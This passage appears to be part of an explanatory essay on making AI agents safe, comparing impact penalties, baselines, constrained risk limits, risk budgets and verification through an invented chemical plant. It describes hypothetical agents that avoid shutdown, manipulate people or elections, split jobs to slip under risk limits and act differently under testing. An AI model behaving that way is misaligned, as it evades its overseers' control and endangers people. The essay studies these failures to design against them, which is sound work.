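Closing the gate only makes the open tunnel take a day longer to reach, so the penalty is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03. Concrete makes two states unreachable, so its penalty is (1 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, extended the idea from states to goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qi(a) be how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i if it began with action a. Then

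penalty(a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of |Qi(a) − Qi(do nothing)|

scale = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of Qi(do nothing)

score(a) = reward(a) − λ × penalty(a) / scale

The weight λ does the same job as μ. For the tunnel, with three invented auxiliary goals, the sums are:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Close the gate | Pour concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the pipes in the tunnel | 10 | 9 | 0 |
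| Keep the control room dry | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Repaint the warehouse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Penalty / scale | 0 | 4 / 25 = 0.16 | 13 / 25 = 0.52 |

Both methods stop the flood, which adds 10 in a million to the expected utility, so the agent prefers the gate because its penalty is smaller. It closes the gate only if λ is below about 62 in a million, because otherwise the penalty outweighs the gain.

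Random goals can help because an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to be correlated with its ability to achieve others. Breaking an expensive machine hampers nearly every goal that involves the factory, probably including the one the owners intended. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue many goals, the owners can correct its objective later and still get what they wanted.

Most of the gate's penalty comes from making the control room drier, which is an improvement. Turner and colleagues penalise improvements because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding in the factory.

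### What should the agent be compared with?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that people want. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because it can't be restored once the diner has eaten it.

An inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, avoids this but can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. An example on Arbital is an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the yearly number of deaths constant. If backup power kept the plant running through a two-day power cut, the agent might then halt production for two days to bring the year's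 output back to the expected figure.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed harm, the agent predicts the effects of both choices some way into the future. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it doesn't penalize inaction or count the same effect twice.

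The stepwise baseline has its own flaw, which Daniel Filan raised with Turner in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. For example, an agent might open the front door on its way out, letting in wind that will soon break a vase. With the door open, "doing nothing" leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as an impact. A plant agent that opened a drain to take a sample could likewise have a reason to leave it running. Filan suggested that the agent might offset the effects of wind but not of people's choices, or offset the effects of steps that were only a means to its goal. Turner thought either might work in practice, but expected both to be messy and to have exploitable gaps.

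### Results from small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the ideal behaviour). Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a box that the agent could push into a corner and then could not get back out. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
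| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In two of the three tests, an agent with no penalty already did well, and adding a penalty with the wrong baseline made it fail. The researchers also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept whichever gave the best true performance after thousands of practice runs. A plant's owners can't let an agent fail thousands of times to find the right weight.

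Turner and colleagues ran five tests of their own, comparing attainable utility preservation with an ordinary agent and with the first version of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses.

| What the agent should do | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a box out of a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
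| Leave its off-switch working | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescue a vase and leave it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Let a pallet reach a worker | Passes | Passes | Passes |

They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains. A version of their own agent that learned by trial and error, without a model to predict events, failed the off-switch test. In the box test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the box out of the corner.

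These worlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced much larger puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It noted that both measures needed more research before they could handle such worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for building or removing patterns, and the researchers counted damage to green cells as a side effect. They used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from 100,000 steps of random play.

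| Task | Side effects, as a share of an ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Agents with a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state did less damage in some of the static tasks but earned less reward, and they usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. These were good results for a general method that was given no information about green cells. But the agents could still do damage while learning, and no task required them to prevent a disaster.

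### Language-model agents

Few researchers seem to have applied such penalties to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on whether these agents' actions are safe or reversible has focused on evaluation, for instance testing agents with a second model that imitates real tools, so that risky actions do no harm.

The closest recent method comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other program that gives an action a score. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each step, the system adjusts the weight:

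new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the owners will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.01 and η = 1, a violation raises λ by 0.99 and each step without one lowers it by 0.01. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests for unethical behaviour, Overman and Bayati report that the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward, and that violation rates closely matched the targets.

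This would work for small, frequent violations at the plant, such as messages to people who aren't on the approved list, but it works badly for accidents because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. The guarantee also depends on the default being safe enough, since a very high λ makes the agent choose the default every time. At the invented plant, doing nothing leaves a yearly risk of 1.11 in 1,000, so no value of λ could meet a limit of 1 in 100,000.

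*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a more specific penalty. Language-model agents granted each other favours, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced harm in cases designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic reports of downstream errors seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours. The researchers had to specify which harm to penalise, so the experiment doesn't test whether a general measure of impact would work.

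### When doing nothing leads to an accident

An agent with a safety goal has to change what would otherwise happen. Suppose the only variable in Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is whether the plant has an accident. Dealing with valve failure lowers the probability of an accident by 1 in 1,000, which raises both u and R by 0.001, for a net gain of (1 − μ) × 0.001. The gain from dealing with any other cause has the same factor of 1 − μ, so no value of μ makes the agent stop after dealing with the flood. It works through the whole list if μ is below 1 and does nothing if μ is above 1.

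The conflict is sharper in an emergency. Suppose the pressure in tank 2 is rising towards 20 bar, the trip has failed, and only the agent can open the relief valve in time. Opening it would cut the probability of an explosion from almost 1 to almost 0. The gain and the impact are both almost 1, so with μ = 2 the agent lets the tank burst.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar case in which a low-impact AI refuses to aim a laser at an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. Their solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, which each work out one of the laser's two coordinates. Each counts its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. When both are running, the laser hits and deflects the asteroid. This fails if each AI can see that the other is running, as two agents reading the same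 plant logs soon would.

Another of their ideas fits the plant better. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and its owners announce whether that share beat all the others. The AI measures its impact by comparing only worlds in which the owners announce that the share won, with and without the AI. It can make a win likely, but the rest of the world has to look much as it would if the owners had picked the winning share by luck.

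For the plant, the event would be a year without an accident, which has a 99.889 per cent chance even without the agent. Preventing an accident would no longer count as impact, but breaking into the supplier's computers still would. Replacing the valve would also count, because the old valve stays in place in an ordinary accident-free year without the agent. The owners could exempt valve replacement too, but the penalty doesn't protect against harm done through anything they exempt.

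A penalty on losses alone allows the agent to rescue the plant without an exemption, because an intact plant leaves more options open than a wrecked one. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes. But a penalty on losses alone also doesn't penalise the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the owners have to choose between an agent that is free to rescue the plant and one that has a reason to accept being switched off.

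A loss-only penalty can also permit too much. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty, because the baseline is a crash. Similarly, the plant agent could empty tank 2 into the river without penalty if an explosion would have polluted the river anyway. A better baseline for the car would be to follow the road, and for the plant it could be the operators' emergency procedure. The agent would then be penalized for polluting the river unless the procedure would have polluted it too. This works only for emergencies that have a written procedure.

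Backup systems cause another problem, which Arbital credits to Armstrong. If a second agent will take over whenever the first one stops, each can calculate that its own inaction would change almost nothing. Both then rate their own impact as close to zero, even if their combined impact is large.

### Freezing the world outside

An agent that loses points when events depart from their expected course can avoid the penalty by forcing events to follow it. Arbital's examples include an AI that alters its programmers so that they do what they would have done without it, and one that secretly builds a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. The plant agent could have a new reason to interfere in politics, to make an election turn out as it would have without the agent.

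Dalrymple includes both the penalty and this danger in *A list of core AI safety problems*. To address the danger, he proposes giving the agent deep uncertainty about human behaviour. The agent would use a wide range of probabilities for what a person will do, rather than a single one, and would judge each plan by the largest divergence it might cause.

Suppose the manager of the transformer supplier may stay or leave, and the agent's ordinary dealings with the company have a 20 per cent chance of changing her decision. The agent could instead pay her enough to make sure she stays. The table shows the chance that she does something different from what she would have done without the agent.

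| What the agent assumes | Leave her alone | Make sure she stays |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance that she would have left | 20% | 10% |
| Any chance from 0 to 100%, judged by the worst case | 20% | 100% |

If the agent has a precise forecast of what a person will do, it prefers to control her. Under deep uncertainty, it doesn't interfere, because it can't rule out that she was going to leave. But this fix is aimed at human behaviour, and an agent with precise forecasts of the weather or the river may still want to control them so that they match the forecasts.

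One commenter asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, since everything an AI does has small effects that spread, and the rule has to allow those while forbidding propaganda. Another commenter doubted that the mathematics for this kind of uncertainty would be finished in time, or would lead to algorithms fast enough for such an ambitious project. Dalrymple largely agreed, and gave his whole plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time. He also accepted that someone could misuse the system by removing the uncertainty and adding a detailed model of how people respond to language.

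### A goal that stops at the fence

The owners could instead state the goal only in terms of variables inside a boundary around the plant. The boundary would be a set of variables through which all influence between the plant and the outside world passes, such as the power line, the water inlet, the gate and the data cable. Statisticians call such a set a Markov blanket. The owners would then write a simple model of how the plant should behave, and the agent would choose actions that make the real plant behave like the model.

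The goal then contains nothing about elections or suppliers, but outside causes still matter because their effects cross the boundary. Of the first four causes on the plant's list, only valve failure starts inside. An agent that forecasts the plant's power supply has the same reasons as before to watch the grid, and to influence it if it can. An agent that doesn't model the outside at all has no such reasons, but it also can't prepare for a power cut or a flood. It can deal only with the valve, which leaves a risk of 1.11 in 10,000, about eleven times the limit.

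Such an agent would also ignore harm from anything it released through the boundary. The owners could add a limit for each harm they thought of, such as toxic gas, waste heat or noise, but an impact penalty was supposed to replace that kind of list. The model of the plant may also be too simple. An agent told to build a fusion reactor, described only as something that turns water into helium and electricity, might deliver a battery and a leaking helium balloon.

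As a compromise, the owners can specify what the plant must withstand, such as three days without outside power and two metres of flood water. Control engineers use a set of allowed disturbances in the same way. The agent can then install a generator and a barrier without studying the grid or the weather, because the owners have already done so. Sabotage is harder to specify because a tampered part looks like any other delivery.

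### Who sets the weight?

All the penalties need a weight, μ, and Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the owners can find it safely. The obvious method is to start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. But a million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the agent straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting at all if any visible action by the agent would attract attention and affect, for example, economic policy.

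In the first tests of attainable utility preservation, the agent never reached its goal when the penalty weight λ was above 1. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that the agent stopped moving when they raised λ far enough. An agent that does nothing is harmless in a game, but it leaves a plant no safer than before.

It is hard to choose one weight, λ, that works for every cause, because the gains from fixing them shrink from one to the next. The agent closes the flood gate only if λ is below about 62 in a million, so suppose the owners set it at 50 in a million. An action that destroyed the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal would then have a penalty of 50 in a million, while fixing the valve gains 1,000 in a million. The agent would still prefer a gentler repair that worked equally well, but if only a drastic one worked, the penalty wouldn't stop it.

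An agent can also keep trying to reduce the penalty without end. Arbital describes a proposed formula with a denominator that could get very close to zero, which made some penalties almost infinite. An agent using that formula would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties, much as the original plant agent spends its effort reducing tiny probabilities of accidents.

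In 2021, Turner still saw practical uses for this research, such as a robot that doesn't break things. He was less hopeful about using it to contain very powerful AI. In the AXRP interview, he imagined that researchers had solved the technical problem and given every developer a reliable knob for how much impact its AI may have. An AI with a higher setting could do more, so competition would push companies to turn the knob up a little further. Each company would choose its own setting, and one reckless choice could be enough to cause a disaster. Turner expected that someone would turn the knob too far.

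## Can safety be a constraint with a stated risk limit, and can anyone check it?

An impact penalty works only if someone finds the right weight for it. The owners could instead make safety a condition that every plan has to meet. "Make the plant as safe as possible" then becomes "run the plant well, with a yearly accident risk below 1 in 100,000". The agent gains nothing by pushing the risk further below the limit. It still has to find the plan that runs the plant best among those that meet the limit, whereas a satisficer could accept any of them.

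### Writing the limit down

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, or a constrained decision problem for short. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common versions. One of the most popular puts the limit on an average:

choose the plan with the highest E[total reward | plan]

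subject to E[total cost | plan] ≤ d

The reward might be tonnes of output. The cost is a number that the designer attaches to each bad event, and d is the limit. A chance constraint limits a probability instead:

P(the plant is in an unsafe state at any time in the year | plan) ≤ d

If a year with an accident counts as 1 unit of damage and any other year as 0, the two conditions are the same, because the average damage is then the probability of an accident. They differ when some accidents do more damage than others. Suppose the owners limit the average damage to $10,000 a year. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 billion explosion would meet that limit on its own, and so would a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million fire. A chance constraint of 1 in 100,000 would allow the explosion risk but rule out the fire risk, because it treats all accidents as equally bad.

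*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the chance constraint as more suitable for safety-critical systems because it covers the whole course of events. The constraint is hard to solve directly, so some researchers instead limit the expected number of unsafe moments, as Wachi and colleagues explain. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe moment, so this limit is cautious. For example, a mishap that leaves the tank unsafe for 20 hours counts 20 times if the agent checks every hour.

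For the invented plant, suppose that each protective measure stops production for a week and so reduces the year's output by 100 tonnes.

| Causes dealt with | Output in tonnes | Yearly accident risk | Below 10 in a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,200 | 1,111 in a million | No |
| 1 | 5,100 | 111 in a million | No |
| 2 | 5,000 | 11.1 in a million | No |
| 3 | 4,900 | 1.11 in a million | Yes |
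| 4 | 4,800 | 0.11 in a million | Yes |

The agent deals with three causes and stops, because a fourth measure would cost 100 tonnes and bring it nothing.

But the AI will also use up any risk the limit allows if doing so increases output. For example, if running the pumps faster would add 50 tonnes and raise the risk from 1.11 to 9.9 in a million, it would run them faster. The owners should therefore set the limit at a risk they are willing to live with every year, not at the worst they could tolerate.

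Output can also become an open-ended goal. An agent that can always sell another tonne has a reason to influence the electricity price, the supplier and perhaps the trade ministry, as long as the accident risk stays within the limit. The owners could prevent some of this by capping the output that counts toward the agent's goal at, say, 4,900 tonnes.

### How an agent learns to keep within a limit

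The usual training method puts a price on the cost and adjusts it until the limit holds. The agent maximises

reward − λ × cost

and after each round of training the price changes:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (measured cost − d)

Overman and Bayati's method for language-model agents uses almost the same rule, with η again setting the size of the adjustment. The adjustment happens during training, where the accidents can be simulated.

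The penalty for an accident is measured in tonnes. New valves reduce output by 100 tonnes and remove a risk of 1 in 1,000, so they become worthwhile once the penalty passes 100,000 tonnes. Backup power becomes worthwhile at 1 million tonnes, the flood barrier at 10 million, and protection against the saboteur at 100 million. The penalty starts at zero, so the agent takes no measures. The risk is then far above the limit, so the penalty rises until it passes 10 million tonnes and the agent adds the flood barrier. This brings the risk below the limit, so the penalty falls and the agent soon removes the barrier.

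The penalty eventually hovers around 10 million tonnes, and the agent includes the barrier in about one round in nine. The average risk over all rounds is then exactly 10 in a million. This solves the problem on paper, but a real plant either has a flood barrier or doesn't, and without one it exceeds the limit. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) proves that, for the problems it studies, a related method converges to a plan that meets the limit without any random choices.

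Other researchers want the limit to hold during training as well. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used such a method to train a humanoid robot to make whole-body movements and a small drone to fly between points without colliding. They prove that an agent that starts within its limit will, with high probability, never exceed it by more than a certain margin. The margin depends on any bias in the agent's estimates and on how many trial runs it makes before each update. They note that the version on the robots doesn't meet all the proof's assumptions.

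Their formula also shows why very low limits are difficult. For a yes-or-no cost, the number of trial runs per update has to be at least

N = 2 × ln(4 / δ) / ε²

where ε is the allowed sampling error in the risk and δ is related to the chance that the guarantee fails at that update. The estimates that guide the update may need more runs still. With δ = 0.05, an error of 1 percentage point takes about 88,000 runs, and an error of 1 in a million takes about 9 trillion. Sharper statistics for rare events would reduce this to tens of millions, which is possible in a simulator but not at a plant.

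### Language models with a threshold on harm

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing to language models. Its method, SITAlign, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. This is meant to produce the most helpful answer whose expected harmlessness score reaches a threshold.

To test whether meeting a threshold was enough, the researchers had one model answer sensitive questions and another score the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless, so raising the scores further would have brought little benefit. They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answers at least as helpful as a baseline model's more often than it did the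 other method's, by a margin of 22.3 per cent. The other method did better on harmlessness, as we would expect from one that keeps trying to increase it.

The threshold in that comparison was loose. It required that, half of the time, GPT-4 rate the answers at least as harmless as the baseline's, so it compared the answers with the baseline without measuring how much harm the answers do.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end. They set some prompts aside, train the model on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit on average harm, and then score its answers to the prompts it hasn't seen. The model passes only if

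average harm + t × (standard deviation / √m) ≤ limit

where m is the number of answers and t depends on the required confidence. Suppose the limit is 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 4. At 90 per cent confidence, 100 answers give an upper bound of about 0.02, so the model fails. With 1,000 answers and the same average, the bound is about −0.34 and it passes. If the model fails, the method returns "no solution found", and people have to decide what to do.

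In 30 trials with a 10 per cent tolerance for error, the method never returned an unsafe model. The researchers also compared it with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average harm without a final test. In one trial at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that people will ask the finished model the same sorts of questions as in the test, but a determined attacker will not.

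The penalty weight on harm can also be found without retraining the model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a small set of prompts and use it to pick the best of several answers. For one small Llama model, the right weight was 0.6. With a lower weight, average harm exceeded the limit, and a higher one reduced helpfulness more than the limit required.

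But when GPT-4o mini judged the same model's answers, its ratings hardly changed with the penalty. The researchers think this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. They may be right, but the result also shows that a model can meet a limit on one learned score with little change in another judge's ratings.

All these limits apply to averages. If one answer in 1,000 does 1,000 units of harm and the others do none, the average is 1, the same as if every answer did 1 unit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This helps only if the reference model is itself safe enough.

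### Putting safety before everything else

The owners may be uneasy about allowing any accident risk and may prefer to tell the agent that safety always comes first. If the agent takes this literally, output matters only when choosing between equally safe plans, and the agent behaves like the original maximiser again. It would choose a plan with a risk of 1.00000 in a million and no output over a plan with a risk of 1.00001 in a million and an output of 4,900 tonnes.

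A ban on any action that might cause an accident would leave the agent without a permitted choice, because every action at a plant carries some risk, including doing nothing. The owners would also struggle to restrain the agent with penalties if they gave safety infinite weight. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, points out that an agent with infinite utility at stake will be very motivated to find loopholes in penalty terms.

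Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the same difficulty for moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They consider an absolutist who believes that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You don't know whether he means to kill them. If he does, shooting him is permissible defence of others, but if he has no idea what he is about to do, he is innocent and the absolutist's rule forbids it.

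A rule never to shoot if there is any chance that he is innocent would forbid almost everything, including prison sentences, because there is always some chance. The obvious alternative is to allow shooting if that chance is below a threshold of, say, 5 per cent.

Jackson and Smith reply with two skiers on different slopes, each about to kill a different group of ten. Suppose each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule allows you to shoot either skier alone, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent.

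Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that a threshold doesn't have to lead to this result. They argued that if the threshold protects each person separately, each skier's own chance of being innocent is what counts, and the two chances shouldn't be added together. This reply has some force where different people bear the risks, but it helps much less at the plant, because every job there endangers the same workers and the same town.

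### Ten jobs that each pass

Suppose the owners set a limit of 10 in a million for each job, and the agent has ten jobs to do this year, each with a 9 in a million chance of causing an accident. Every job passes. Together they bring the risk to

1 − (1 − 0.000009)^10 ≈ 90 in a million

The agent could even get a forbidden job past the limit by dividing it into smaller ones.

A risk limit on each job can also block work that makes the plant safer. Suppose replacing the valve on tank 2 has a 20 in a million chance of causing an accident during the work. A limit below that would forbid the job, even though the new valve would remove a risk of 1,000 in a million.

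Some limits can be enforced by checking each action separately. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives two examples, a robot's minimum distance from an obstacle and a maximum drug dose at each step, and notes that such limits are much harder to handle than limits on long-run averages. A robot that always keeps its distance never collides, however many steps it takes. A limit on risk is different because each action that passes the check still adds some risk.

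### A risk budget for the whole year

The natural reply is to give the agent one budget for everything it does:

background risk + risk of job 1 + risk of job 2 + … ≤ 10 in a million

The probability of at least one accident is never more than this sum, even if the risks are connected, so the agent can add them up. After the first three measures, the plant has a background risk of 1.11 in a million, which leaves 8.89 in a million for jobs. Each of the ten jobs would exceed that on its own. The agent has to find gentler methods that average no more than 0.89 in a million per job, or ask the owners what to leave out.

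The budget also has to include risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent recalculates every month and checks only whether the risk from now until December is below the limit. Once January passes without an accident, January's risk no longer counts, so the agent starts each month with the full allowance. If it uses 9 in a million a month, the total for the year is 108 in a million. To prevent this, the agent needs a running total of the risk it has used. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparable variable to a language model's decision problem. The variable tracks the status of the safety constraint, so that the choice of each word can depend on it.

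A risk budget creates odd incentives near the end of the year. If the agent still has 5 in a million of allowed risk left on 20 December, it can skip inspections and run the pumps faster without penalty. If it has none left in November and a valve begins to leak, even a sensible repair would break the limit. The owners could reserve part of the budget for repairs and let the agent carry a limited amount of unused risk into the next year.

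The length of the period matters even more. Cordiano and colleagues study risk limits that cover all future time. For the plant, such a limit might be a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever having an accident. A background risk of 1.11 in a million a year would reach that limit in nine years. To stay within it, the agent has to keep lowering the yearly risk, so it has to keep working through the list of causes, which is the endless task that the limit was supposed to end.

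Somebody also has to decide how much activity one risk budget covers, and arithmetic alone can't settle that. A company with 100 plants that each meet the limit has a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. This is the problem of the ten jobs on a larger scale. People who live near one plant may care only about that plant, while the insurer and the government have to think about all of them.

### How many years without an accident?

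A risk budget is only as reliable as the risk estimates behind it. The agent shouldn't be the only one to make those estimates, because a lower estimate lets it produce more. The plant's own record would be the most convincing independent evidence, but confirming a very low risk takes a very long record.

Let p be the true yearly risk. The probability of n years without an accident is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a risk of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, we need a record so long that it would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of staying clean at that risk:

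(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that they meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the owners need about 300,000 plant-years without an accident. A thousand identical plants would take 300 years to accumulate that many, and a single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 plant-years. Forty years without an accident at one plant would rule out only a yearly risk above about 7 per cent.

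Chittepu, Metevier and their colleagues set a tolerance of 10 per cent and had 30 clean trials. By the same rule, those trials were just enough to support the tolerance, because three divided by 30 is 10 per cent.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without needing help, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the calculation above, confidence in that claim is about 63 per cent, and 95 per cent confidence would take 3 million miles. The paper adds that the claim holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, human drivers may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them. At the plant, a software update that changes how the agent behaves would arguably restart the count.

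Engineers can show that a system's failure probability is low with fewer tests if they test its parts separately. Suppose two pressure sensors each fail 1 time in 1,000, and an accident requires both to fail at once. About 3,000 tests of each sensor without a failure support those figures. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million tests of the pair to show directly. But if 1 per cent of failures affect both sensors, perhaps because of a shared manufacturing fault, the probability is about 11 in a million, and testing each sensor separately can't reveal this.

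Simulations don't solve the problem either. A computer might simulate 300,000 plant-years in a day, but a run with no accidents shows only that the simulated plant is safe.

### When the argument is wrong

When the record is too short, the case for a very low risk must rest on an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of particle colliders as one of their examples. An expert's estimate is the probability of an accident if the argument is sound. It leaves out the risk from a flawed argument, and this omission matters more the lower the estimate is. The plant agent's list of known causes had the same gap, because it left out the agent's 1 per cent doubt about its own model.

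Suppose an analyst calculates that the plant has a 1 in a billion chance of exploding this year. Suppose also that one such analysis in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of an explosion in those cases is 1 in 10,000. Possible mistakes then add 100 in a billion to the risk, a hundred times the analyst's estimate. Better engineering that cut the estimate to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total.

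The mistake can lie in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case or in the calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. More careful arithmetic would not have corrected that assumption, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

A second argument can help if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1.1 in a billion. Arguments from two teams are not independent if both teams take their failure rates from the same handbook.

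### Proofs about a model of the plant

Dalrymple and his co-authors think that tests alone can't establish the safety of very capable AI systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what nobody knows for certain.
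- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

For the plant, the specification could be the chance constraint with its limit of 1 in 100,000. The agent, or another AI, would submit a plan with a proof that the plan meets this limit. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it can be a simple mechanical task, so the owners don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The agent can stop once the verifier accepts the proof, because it gets no credit for proving a lower risk than the specification requires.

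In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple says that with such a system, people would check the model and the specification but not the plan, since scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. He accepts that nobody could know enough to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, so he aims for guaranteed bounds on probabilities.

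The guarantee holds only in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want that model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. This is very hard for a plant, because the list of things that could cause harm is endless and includes some that nobody has thought of. The model could allow for unknown causes with a wide range of probabilities, but the verifier would then have to use the highest risk in that range. If the model puts the plant's risk somewhere between 0.5 and 12 in a million, no proof can show that the plant meets a limit of 10 in a million, even if the true risk is 1 in a million.

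One commenter on Dalrymple's list doubted that the checking was feasible even in principle, because a realistic model has too many possible states. Dalrymple replied that a verifier can use a coarser version of the model and still get a sound bound, though the bound may be too loose for the plan to be approved. The AI's plan would then go unused, which he considers a harmless failure, though it is less harmless for a plant that needs an operator today. He also agreed that existing checking methods won't scale well, and said the hardest part is building a framework for the world model.

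Another commenter asked how anyone could formally specify a catastrophe such as AI-driven persuasion that leaves people unable to think sensibly. An explosion is much easier to define, so a plant is a relatively good place to try the approach.

Some later work has produced guarantees for narrower tasks. Ji and colleagues treat writing an answer as a constrained decision problem and show that solving it gives safe answers with a probability approaching 1. The bound from Mestres and colleagues applies to robots in training. In both cases, someone has to supply the safety constraint, and the guarantee covers only what that constraint includes.

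### Building in a margin

Long before engineers could calculate small probabilities, they made structures safe partly by building them stronger than seemed necessary. A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the greatest load its designers expect. American rules for airliners generally require a factor of 1.5. Tank 2 at the plant could burst above 20 bar and normally holds 12, so its factor is about 1.7.

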